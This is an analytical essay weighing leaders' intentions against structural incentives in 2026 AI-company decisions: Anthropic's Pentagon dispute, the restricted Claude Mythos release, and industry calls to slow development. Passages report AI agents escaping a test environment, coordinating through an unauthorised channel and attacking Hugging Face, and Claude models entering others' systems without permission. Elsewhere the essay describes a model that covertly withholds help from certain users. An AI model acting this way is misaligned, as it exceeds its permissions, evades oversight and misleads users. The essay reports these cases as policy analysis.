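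Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Lin suspended the penalties on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that most of them were illegal. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public.

On 25 September 2026, two of three judges at the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, they held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. The third judge, Karen Henderson, objected that Congress had written the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage.

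The two rulings leave Anthropic partly protected. Lin's injunction still blocks the wider ban, but defence contractors must comply with the designation that the appeals court upheld (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products by September. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably grant the request (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

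### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out the main clauses and three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. Anthropic had also drawn the first two.

| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's contract |
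|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful uses except two | All lawful purposes |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even where it is legal | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | No use in fully autonomous weapons | No independent direction of weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
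| Safeguards after delivery | Mainly the contract | Use only through the cloud, with filters that OpenAI runs and its security-cleared staff |

OpenAI's weapons clause depends partly on Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes could not loosen it. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) draws attention to the clause's words "consistent with applicable law". The published text leaves some doubt about OpenAI's reading, because it gives a date for a 2023 directive on testing autonomous weapons, but the ban itself refers to law, regulation and policy without giving a date.

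On 2 March OpenAI announced stronger terms on surveillance. The new terms ban deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies, which was the example Amodei had given. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement.

OpenAI relied on technical control as well as wording. It runs its models on cloud servers and can update the filters that check how the Pentagon uses them. Anthropic handed its models over to the Pentagon or a contractor, and Lin found that the company could neither see how they were used nor shut them down. The appeals court's majority disagreed, holding that Anthropic could enforce its restrictions by training them into the model.

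Less is public about Google and xAI. Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil, in December 2025, and Hegseth announced in January that xAI's Grok would follow. His order of 9 January covers any later contract with either company. He told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had "never raised" Anthropic's concerns, but he was trying to win a negotiation, so this is weak evidence that Google and xAI accepted the terms without reservation.

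### How close the comparison is

Of the decisions from 2015 to 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers to the Pentagon come closest to a controlled experiment. The two companies were alike in many of the ways that matter to a structural account. Both sold closed models near the frontier, rented most of their compute and relied on investors. Yet within the same week, they gave the Pentagon different answers about a very similar clause. Competition and government pressure acted on both companies, so either pressure can explain the difference only if it affected one company more than the other.

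Anthropic's and OpenAI's negotiations with the Pentagon fall well short of a controlled comparison. Anthropic was under threat and defending restrictions it already had, while OpenAI was seeking new business. OpenAI also negotiated when the Pentagon badly needed a replacement for Claude, which was then the only model authorised for classified networks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic sues Pentagon, Trump administration over "supply chain risk" designation*. That need may have helped OpenAI get better terms.

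It is also unclear whether Anthropic could have had the same contract. OpenAI said it had asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every developer and did not know why Anthropic had not reached a deal. Amodei told CBS News that the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's exceptions "in any meaningful way" in the terms it sent. Michael's email of 4 March suggests that the two sides later came close to an agreement. If so, Anthropic may have been holding out for better wording than OpenAI accepted, rather than for something the Pentagon could never grant.

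### The case for intentions

Anthropic's leaders had stated their position before it began to cost the company money. The company's rules for military customers had banned both uses from the start, well before the Pentagon objected. In January 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments. Negotiations had already begun by then, so the essay is weaker evidence than the rules.

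Anthropic knew about the threat before it refused the Pentagon's terms. It told the court that the full penalties could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the most it could earn in a year from the $200 million agreement. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the designation, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

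Anthropic refused, although an analyst who considered only the threat and the rivals waiting to take the contract would have expected it to give in. Its refusal therefore looks like restraint against its own interests.

Anthropic's executives gave the estimate of billions in a lawsuit, where a large loss helped their case. The company was more reassuring to customers, arguing in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that Hegseth had no legal power to stop contractors from using Claude in their other work. A week later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation did not affect the vast majority of customers. Both accounts can be true, since the larger loss assumes that the government could enforce everything Hegseth had announced.

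Anthropic's leaders may therefore have expected the courts to remove most of the penalty. But even if they saw only a one-in-ten chance of losing $2 billion, refusing carried an expected loss of $200 million, as much as the entire agreement was worth.

The rulings also differ on why Anthropic was penalised. If the appeals court is right, it was for refusing the clause, and any rival that refused could have expected the same. If Lin is right, much of the penalty was for refusing in public. In that case, a quieter refusal might have lost Anthropic little more than the contract, and its leaders chose to risk more than they needed to to keep their two bans.

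OpenAI signed even though its leaders claimed to share both of Anthropic's red lines, so stated aims alone do not explain its decision. The companies disagreed about how to protect those limits. OpenAI trusted its filters, its staff and existing law, while Amodei thought existing law permitted some of the surveillance he feared. In a leaked message to staff, he called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", though he later apologised for the tone and said the message did not reflect his considered views.

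OpenAI's leaders said they signed because they believed the military needed strong AI models and because they wanted to calm the conflict between the government and AI developers. They also opposed the designation of Anthropic. These aims may have been sincere, but signing also served OpenAI's commercial interest by taking a customer from a close rival. Anthropic's refusal is therefore better evidence for the intention-based account than OpenAI's acceptance.

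### Could Anthropic's position explain its refusal?

A structuralist can answer that refusing served Anthropic's interests after all. That answer is more convincing if an analyst could have measured the relevant interests before 27 February, and if those interests also explain why the other companies accepted.

| Feature of a company's position | Measurable beforehand? | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
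| Contract size relative to revenue | Yes | Anthropic can afford to refuse, and Google even more so |
| Dependence on business customers | Yes | Anthropic should accept, because the threatened ban covers contractors |
| Reputation with consumers | Roughly, from surveys | Both should refuse, and OpenAI has more users to lose |
| Reputation in hiring | Roughly, from pay and staff surveys | Both should refuse, especially Anthropic |
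| Ties to the administration | Yes | xAI should accept; unclear for Anthropic |
| Control of the classified market | Yes | Anthropic can hold out for better terms |

The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year to Anthropic. WFTV's *Anthropic sues Trump administration seeking to undo 'supply chain risk' designation* put the company's projected revenue for 2026 at $14 billion, so the agreement was worth about 0.7% of revenue. For Grok, which earned less than $1 billion a year, an agreement of that size would have added more than 10% to revenue. The size of the contract relative to revenue helps to explain why xAI was keener than Anthropic. It doesn't explain Google's response, because Google could have turned the money down more easily than any of the others.

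Anthropic's dependence on business customers gave it a reason to accept the Pentagon's terms. More than 500 customers were paying it at least $1 million a year, and Hegseth had threatened to cut it off from companies that worked with the military. Some large customers stayed, though Anthropic could not have counted on that in February. Thubron reported in *Anthropic says it will sue Pentagon over supply chain risk label* that Microsoft kept Claude in its products for clients outside defence.

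Reputation is the most natural structural explanation, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI was less reluctant to sign than Anthropic. OpenAI had more consumers to lose, so it should have been at least as reluctant if consumer goodwill had decided the matter. The government suggested a version of this explanation in the memo justifying the designation, where Michael accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for its own public relations. Anthropic did benefit. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reports that after OpenAI announced its deal, people uninstalled ChatGPT at nearly four times the usual rate and Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States.

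Hiring better fits the difference in how the developers responded. TechRadar's *Anthropic sues Pentagon over “supply chain risk” designation* reported that OpenAI's head of robotics resigned over the deal. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had recruited many people who cared about safety, and it had a new reason to reassure them because, on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, it had withdrawn its promise to pause.

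An analyst could have estimated in advance how much interest Anthropic had in keeping its staff, for example from how much pay recruits gave up to join. Without such an estimate, the explanation is easy to fit to whatever Anthropic did. The explanation also depends partly on the founders' aims, because those aims attracted the staff.

Political ties explain the severity of the penalties better than they explain the refusal. Thubron noted that Amodei was one of the few prominent technology leaders who had neither made large donations to Trump nor praised him publicly. A company that officials dislike may gain little from a concession if they are likely to punish it anyway, but it also has more to fear from defying them, so poor ties don't clearly predict a refusal. The prediction is clearer for xAI, which had more reason to accept because its owner, SpaceX, also sold heavily to the government.

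Government lawyers later suggested that accepting the clause would not have spared Anthropic the penalties, arguing in court that the company could still have secretly altered its models. But Anthropic's leaders had to decide in February, when Hegseth was telling them that they would avoid the penalties if they agreed.

### Four weeks without an advantage

Anthropic's hold on the classified market is the best evidence for the structural account, because no rival shared it and an analyst could have known about it beforehand. Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and the Pentagon kept using Claude in the war with Iran after announcing the ban. A company that is hard to replace can reasonably gamble that the buyer will back down. When Amodei refused the terms, he said he hoped the Pentagon would reconsider.

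This advantage shrank within hours, when OpenAI announced its agreement. If Anthropic had only been gambling on being irreplaceable, it should then have become much more willing to accept the Pentagon's clause. It kept negotiating and offered to supply its models at nominal cost during the changeover, but it had not accepted the clause by 26 March, when Lin suspended most of the penalties. Those four weeks give the strongest evidence that the leaders' aims mattered, because the penalties were in force, a replacement was available and nobody knew how the courts would rule.

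Anthropic's later conduct is less informative, because after the injunction holding firm did it far less harm, and giving in would have lost it the goodwill it had gained. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was on course to exceed the $14 billion projected for the whole year. The government cited Anthropic's rising valuation to show that it had suffered little. Lin replied that the company's success reflected her injunction, and that the harm could return if the penalties did.

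### The price of the next refusal

Anthropic's refusal changed who supplied the Pentagon more than what the Pentagon could buy. The military still obtained a frontier model for "all lawful purposes" from OpenAI, though OpenAI kept the model on cloud servers and excluded the intelligence agencies. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's point about total risk applies here, because a company can be free to refuse even when its refusal does little to prevent the use it objects to.

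The penalties have also changed the incentives for other developers. In October 2026, 17 former national security officials told the appeals court that no company could keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. If the September ruling stands, the next developer to receive such a demand will know much more about the consequences of refusing, and more companies would likely accept, whatever their leaders think of the terms.

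## Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and declined to sell it to the public. Either the company's position or its leaders' stated aims could explain this decision, so it is much harder to interpret than Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in February, which is useful evidence about its leaders' aims.

### What Anthropic released, and to whom

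Anthropic said it restricted the release because of the model's skill at hacking. A hacker has to find a vulnerability, or flaw, in a piece of software and then develop an exploit, a way of using the flaw to crash the software or take control of it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model also worked out by itself how to combine several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to take complete control of a machine.

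Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos so they could search their own systems for flaws before attackers had a similar model. On 7 April, it opened the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which it would charge $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of its Opus models.

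Anthropic said it restricted the release of Claude Mythos because of the model's large increase in capabilities, although the company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to restrict the release. It hoped to sell equally capable models to everyone once it had safeguards that blocked the most dangerous answers, and planned to try these safeguards on a weaker model first.

Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Anyone could buy Claude Fable 5, which uses classifiers to detect requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and passes most of them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the hacking safeguards. Anthropic charged $10 and $50 per million tokens for either version.

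### How dangerous was it?

Caution can explain the restriction only if the model was dangerous, or if Anthropic's leaders believed it was. Some observers doubted the danger. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted a sceptic who suspected hype because Anthropic was describing a powerful model that most outsiders could not test.

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), two days after Fable 5 came out. The review combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model develops exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5. Some people had thought the two models were equally good at hacking, which Epoch attributed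 partly to tests of an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Glasswing partners received.

The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for a lot of extra searching, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked code library on which the maintainers had already used several AI tools.

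The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Anthropic therefore did not invent the danger, but its list of newly discovered flaws may exaggerate how much better Mythos Preview was than older models at finding them.

### Four explanations and their predictions

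Anthropic might have restricted Mythos Preview out of caution, because it had too few chips to serve the model widely, because a model too dangerous to sell attracts attention, or to stop rivals from copying the model through distillation. These four explanations make different predictions.

| Explanation | When general release comes | Price | Who gets access first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution about misuse | When safeguards work | Low or free for defenders | Those who can fix important software |
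| Too little compute | When more chips arrive | High enough to limit demand | Those who pay most |
| Publicity | Soon, while interest lasts | No clear prediction | Famous partners, with few outside tests |
| Protection against copying | When the developer can detect copying, or rivals have caught up | No clear prediction | Trusted customers, but not rival developers |

Caution can fit the intention-based account, but like the other three it can also fit the structural account, because a company's position can make the company cautious. If criminals had used Claude for a wave of attacks, Anthropic would have faced lawsuits, angry business customers and stricter regulation. The criminals would also have attacked software run by Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's compute.

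Anthropic's lead over its competitors also gave it room to be careful. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team that is comfortably ahead can take more safety precautions, and Amodei said in an interview published in June that Anthropic was "very far ahead right now on model quality" (*Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). An analyst could therefore have predicted a careful release from this lead alone, without knowing anything about Amodei's beliefs.

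### Who got in, and at what price

The choice of partners fits fairly well with caution as the motive for restricting the release. Many of them maintain software that other people depend on, and some are open-source groups with little money. A company that was short of chips and cared only about revenue would have sold access to the highest bidders. The free use is little evidence of how many chips Anthropic had. Even at full price, it was worth $100 million, less than 1% of the revenue the company expected in the second quarter, so Anthropic could have afforded to give it away and still lacked the chips to serve everyone.

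A shortage of compute also doesn't explain why Anthropic turned away customers who would have paid. The company could have offered Mythos Preview to anyone at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, then raised the price until demand matched what its chips could serve.

Fear of copying does not explain the choice of partners well, because they include Google and Microsoft, which both develop their own models. Anthropic had also already cut off customers in China, at a cost of several hundred million dollars, according to the published summary of *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, though that ban would not have stopped a determined copier from using someone else's account.

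The well-known companies given access also make the software most people use, so publicity is not the only possible reason for including them. The independent programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, thought the restriction sounded necessary. Anthropic also let AISI test the model, risking a public contradiction that a company making an empty claim would have avoided.

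From late April, Anthropic no longer decided alone who could use the model. It wanted to add about 70 organisations to the original 50, but the White House objected. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, officials feared misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough compute to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own use of the model. A small group of outsiders from a private online forum had already gained access on the day of the announcement.

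The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among the officials who thought Anthropic had less compute than its competitors. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson's reply that "Compute is not a constraint". The reply was about access for 70 more organisations, not millions of customers, and a company negotiating with the government has good reason to sound well supplied, so it doesn't settle whether Anthropic could have served the public in April.

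### Why June?

The date of the general release does not show whether Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos out of caution or for lack of compute, because new safeguards and new chips arrived at about the same time. Anthropic had leased SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in May. The new model was also priced 60% below Mythos Preview, which suggests that it was cheaper to run, that Anthropic had more chips, or both.

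Anthropic was still short of compute in June, however, when it released Fable 5 to the public. It included the model in its subscriptions for only two weeks, after which subscribers would have to pay for each use until the company had enough capacity. A similar staged release might have been possible in April, unless the shortage was much worse then.

The best evidence against the compute explanation is that Anthropic kept Mythos 5 restricted. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model at the same price, so an answer from either should take about the same amount of compute. Anthropic sold Fable 5, which has safeguards against hacking, to everyone, and sold Mythos 5, which lacks those safeguards, to a small group. Concern about rivals copying the model does not explain the restriction either, since on most subjects they could learn as much from Fable 5.

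Concern about copying affected how Anthropic built Fable 5. One of its classifiers screens for large-scale distillation. According to documentation quoted in Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, another safeguard makes the model less helpful to people building frontier language models, without telling them. Anthropic justified this safeguard by citing the danger of speeding up the developers most willing to break its rules. It also protects Anthropic's lead over rivals, and it does nothing to prevent hacking.

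Anthropic's caution also had limits. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the company released Fable 5 to the public less than three months after it had found no safeguards sufficient. Outside testers had searched for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on almost any request. But AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test, and Anthropic released the model anyway. Anthropic wrote that its priority was to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, even if that meant blocking many harmless requests.

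We don't know how much the restriction cost Anthropic. In the interview summary, Amodei says that withholding Mythos hurt the company commercially but gives no figure, and a chief executive has an incentive to describe a popular decision as a sacrifice. Anthropic would have lost the profit on nine weeks of sales to the general public, minus whatever it earned by using the same chips for other models. If Anthropic was short of chips, that loss could have been small. The shortage may therefore have mattered more because it made the restriction cheap than because it gave Anthropic a reason to restrict the model.

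### Did other developers follow?

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale, although the model was ahead of the trend in hacking and about as good at it as the early version of Mythos Preview. Differences between the companies' leaders could explain these choices, but the race model also predicts them. A developer that is behind gains more from releasing what it has, and a model that is worse at hacking is less dangerous to release. In July, Moonshot went further and published the weights of Kimi K3, which was even weaker at hacking.

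OpenAI also restricted the initial release of its next model, GPT-5.6, but according to DW it had been asked to limit access to vetted partners. If OpenAI restricted the release because of that request, the restriction is not evidence that OpenAI was following Anthropic's example or that its leaders had become more cautious.

### The government closes Fable 5 for 18 days

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department. Fortune (2026) reported that the order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic responded that evening by switching off both models for everyone.

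The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, so most of what we know about its purpose comes from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says officials seemed to have learned of a jailbreak that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The jailbreak had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known, and Anthropic found that GPT-5.5 and other public models could identify them without it.

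Anthropic obeyed the order but argued against it. It supported a legal power to block unsafe releases but wanted a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. It warned that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify recalling a model, developers could release almost nothing.

Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* asks why a company that considered Mythos so dangerous would release Fable 5, and then fight a government that was doing what the company claimed to want. If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, a careful developer could have objected to the order in good faith, but a developer that cared only about sales would also have objected and might have used the same arguments. Anthropic's protest is therefore as hard to interpret as its original restriction of Mythos.

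The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). Officials had closed off access to the most capable public model within hours, without a new law. The risk that the government will do so again gives every American developer a reason to consult officials before a launch, so any structural account of releases after June 2026 has to include that risk.

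### Two rivals withhold the same kind of finding

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*.

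Earlier, in July, Anthropic had published a full account of an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. One of its researchers had developed the attack with Mythos Preview. Anthropic had told HAWK's designers in June and shown the government advance copies of the account. HAWK was only a proposal, whereas the weaknesses announced in December affect cryptography that people rely on. Anthropic therefore published the less dangerous finding and withheld the more dangerous one, as a cautious developer would. A shortage of chips cannot explain the difference, because publishing a paper takes almost no compute.

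However, the companies' positions also predict this choice. Both depend on this cryptography and plan to replace it in their own systems by the first half of 2027. They also consulted the government closely on what to disclose. Amodei and Altman are rivals who gave the Pentagon different answers in February, so their agreement in December suggests that something in their shared situation mattered more than either man's character. That could have been government pressure or a danger that any responsible person would recognise.

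Anthropic and OpenAI showed less restraint in their research than in what they published. The National Security Agency had reportedly asked them to suspend their work on cryptography, but they appeared to be continuing it, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). They argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Stopping research could also lose a developer its lead, while withholding a method does it little harm.

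### Evidence from inside the company

Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview is weak evidence about whether its leaders cared about misuse or only about the company's interests, because both accounts predict it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaders who cared about misuse would have restricted the model with 90% probability, and leaders who cared only about the company's interests with 80% probability. For someone who began with even odds, the restriction multiplies the odds that the leaders cared about misuse by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, which raises the probability from 50% to only 53%.

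A detail is stronger evidence when it is much more likely under one explanation than another. Suppose caution had a 90% chance of keeping Mythos 5 restricted in June, and a compute shortage alone had a 10% chance. The continued restriction would then raise the odds of caution over a compute shortage from even to nine to one. But this would make only one structural explanation less likely. It would not show whether leaders feared the harm itself or feared lawsuits and regulators, which would be another structural explanation.

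Anthropic's internal capacity plans from March 2026 would show whether it had enough chips for a general release of Claude Mythos in April. If the plans set aside chips for a general release and the leaders cancelled it after seeing the hacking tests, a compute shortage was not the reason for the restriction. Revenue forecasts from the same weeks would show how much revenue the leaders expected to lose by restricting the release.

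The schedule for Fable 5 would also be informative, especially if the safeguards and the chips were ready on different dates. Leaders worried about misuse would have waited for the safeguards even if chips sat idle. The leaders' plans for responding if a rival released an equally capable model first would be more revealing. A plan to match the rival at once would support the structural account, while a plan to wait for working safeguards despite losing customers would support the intention-based one. For the cryptographic findings, the most useful record would be dated messages showing whether each company had decided to withhold its methods before it spoke to the government.

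## The call to slow down in September 2026 and what followed

Anthropic and OpenAI could each withhold a cryptographic finding without falling behind the other. Slowing the development of new models is harder, because a company that slows down alone gives its rivals time to catch up or pull ahead. In September 2026 the heads of four leading developers nevertheless said the industry should deliberately slow capability gains so that safety work can keep up, which they called pacing.

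### From a staff letter to Amodei's essay

The idea had been spreading inside the companies for months. According to the forum post *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, Anthropic argued in June that frontier development needed a pause but that the company could not pause alone because of less cautious rivals. Many readers thought the argument was insincere. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing frontier development. Fortune (2026) reported that some of Anthropic's senior leaders also signed it.

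The same month, OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped from an isolated test environment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 had joined the attack, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Anthropic later reported four cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission during tests.

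By 1 September Anthropic had paused some of its training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and had researchers who normally train new models work on safeguards instead. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its usual work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune this was a good first step but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of separate decisions by each company.

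OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay on 6 September, a few days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. He called for extreme caution and for voluntary slowdowns until developers had common safety standards.

Six days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which had convinced him that a more capable group of agents, equally out of control, could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the danger, but he wrote that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

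Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access to its systems, similar to an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

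Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei did not propose to stop training models. 24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик* lists several levels of ambition for his third step: a ban on clearly dangerous uses, joint testing before release, a limit on the speed of self-improvement, and a general slowdown or pause. He considered the last unlikely in the near future because some country might cheat.

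Altman replied the same day that he agreed and that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon gave his support. Musk later added that he thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported. This qualification would change the proposal a great deal.

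### What six companies signed at the White House

On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* named the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Each company agreed to set up four layers of control:

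- internal monitoring of its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether they break into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether this monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord has no common auditor or testing method and no penalties, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

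The third layer resembles the first step of Amodei's plan, though the accord does not give auditors the same access as employees. The accord has no equivalent of his second step, because the signatories accepted no limit on how fast they develop AI. All six could therefore sign without changing their schedules. Nvidia, which sells chips to the other five, would have had an obvious reason to refuse an accord that reduced the amount of training.

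Four developers signed an agreement with the government that did not cover the speed of AI development, seventeen days after their leaders publicly agreed that the industry should slow down. Trump opposed new rules, so the omission may reflect what he would accept more than what the companies wanted.

### When two companies would slow down without a law

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh finished on 24 September, examines whether companies that care only about profit could pace themselves without government intervention. In their model, two companies each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A company's capability is its total progress so far. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

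There is no danger while both companies stay at or below the threshold. Once the more capable one goes above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits. Unless that happens, a company's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at a lower rate, β, with its rival's. Unlike the companies in Gan's model, which choose once, these two can watch each other and respond.

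The results depend on how dangerous it is to be above the threshold. In the simplest case, this danger is a constant rate, λ, and two comparisons determine the results.

1. If both companies race instead of keeping level with the threshold, each makes extra progress of 1 − g. Its own progress helps it and its rival's hurts it, so its profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When λ is lower than this, racing is more profitable even for the two together, and pacing cannot last.
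2. Now suppose one company leads and its rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to the pace of the threshold, it loses (1 − g)α of growth, but it avoids the danger for as long as it stays ahead. When λ is higher than (1 − g)α, the leader gains by slowing down anyway, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

Between the two cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria. As an example with invented numbers, suppose α is 40% a year, β is 20% and the threshold rises at half of full speed. Racing is then the only equilibrium when the danger is below 10% a year, and pacing is the only one when it is above 20%.

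The middle range leaves room for expectations. Take a leader that is level with the threshold, three months of full-speed progress ahead of its rival, and discounts future profits at 30% a year. If it slows to the threshold's pace, a racing rival catches up in six months. The rival may then slow down too, or it may keep racing, in which case the leader speeds up again. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give these values, measured in years of the leader's current profits:

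| | Danger of 12% a year | Danger of 18% a year |
|---|---|---|
| The leader races | 4.55 | 3.57 |
| It slows down, and the rival joins in | 4.77 | 4.77 |
| It slows down, and the rival keeps racing | 4.38 | 3.54 |
| Chance of the rival joining at which slowing pays | 43% | 3% |

In each column the companies' resources, customers and payoffs are fixed, yet the leader's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. An analyst who knows only the structure can establish that there are two stable outcomes here, but cannot predict which one the companies will reach. In the 12% column, the leader should slow down only if it thinks its rival has at least a 43% chance of following, while in the 18% column almost any chance is enough. Leaders who disagree about the danger will therefore also disagree about how likely a rival must be to follow before they should slow down.

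Public statements like those of 12 September may therefore affect what companies do. If Altman's reply made Amodei think OpenAI was more likely to join a slowdown, it could change Anthropic's best choice even though neither company's position had changed. But replying on social media is easy, and a company that intended to keep racing would also have reason to do it, because it would want its rival to slow down.

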